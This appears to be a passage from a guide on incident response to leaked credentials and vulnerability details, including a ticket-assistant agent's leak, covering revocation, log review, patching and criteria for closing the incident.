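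The team should search the places listed in the inventory for every copy of the credential, preferably using a fingerprint computed from it, because typing the credential itself into a search box may store it in another log. Although the credential no longer works, the locations of its copies show who could have read it and when. A file that held one credential may also hold others that still work.

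A review of what someone did with a leaked credential has to start from the day it was first exposed, not the day somebody noticed. A thief who logs in with a valid credential looks much like the program it was issued to, so a search for failed logins may find nothing. Help Net Security advises looking for new keys, accounts and permissions, any of which would let a thief back in.

Attackers stole identities belonging to a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise and used them to try to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, according to Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*. Microsoft found added credentials and changed permissions in some of those systems. ConnectWise could disable its own connections, but it couldn't tell what the attackers had changed in each customer's system, so the customers had to check for themselves.

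If the credential opened a store of other credentials, the team has to treat those as leaked too and repeat the response for each one, starting with revocation. Access logs can shorten that list by showing which credentials the thief opened, but only if the company turned on logging before the theft. Microsoft's incident response team warns that investigations of Azure Key Vault are much harder without detailed logs.

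**Removing the cause** comes last because it doesn't affect what a thief already has. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw within a day of identifying it in Azure API Management, a gateway that stores credentials for the services behind it. But the credentials that attackers may have taken still worked, according to Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (2026), and customers had to replace them. For the ticket assistant, removing the cause might mean deleting a debugging line or moving an access token into a broker. The team should then add the run that leaked to its regular test.

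### When the leaked item is a vulnerability detail

Leaked vulnerability details can't be revoked, so the response starts with making the flaw harder to reach. If the report on the login page leaks, the company can switch off the affected feature or let only known addresses connect to it while engineers finish the patch. If the flaw is in someone else's software, the company should tell the maintainers at once, because the usual disclosure period is meant for flaws whose details are still private.

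Finding copies of leaked vulnerability details is more urgent than finding copies of a revoked credential, because the details remain useful to attackers until users install the patch. Checking whether anyone has used them is also harder, because the thief doesn't have to log in with anything the company issued. Investigators instead look for attempts to trigger the flaw, possibly on other companies' machines.

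Patching also takes much longer than revocation. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A company should therefore keep watching for attacks for months after it releases a patch, and it may need to warn its largest users directly.

### When to call the work done

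Eurasia Review argues for testable revocation, which means checking that access has gone instead of assuming so. The same approach suits the rest of the response. A company can close the incident when all of these are true:

- Someone has tried the old credential, and any access tokens obtained with it, and the service refused them.
- The records cover the whole period of exposure, and someone has accounted for every action in them. If records are missing, the company has replaced every credential the thief could have reached.
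- Every account, key and permission created in that period has an owner who confirms it.
- A search of every place in the inventory finds no working copy.
- The run that leaked before the repair is now clean, the positive control still works, and the number of clean ordinary runs suits the agent's daily workload.
- The agent can still do its job, so nobody has a reason to paste the credential back.
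- For a vulnerability detail, the input that triggered the flaw no longer works on any machine the company runs, and other users of the software know that they need the patch.
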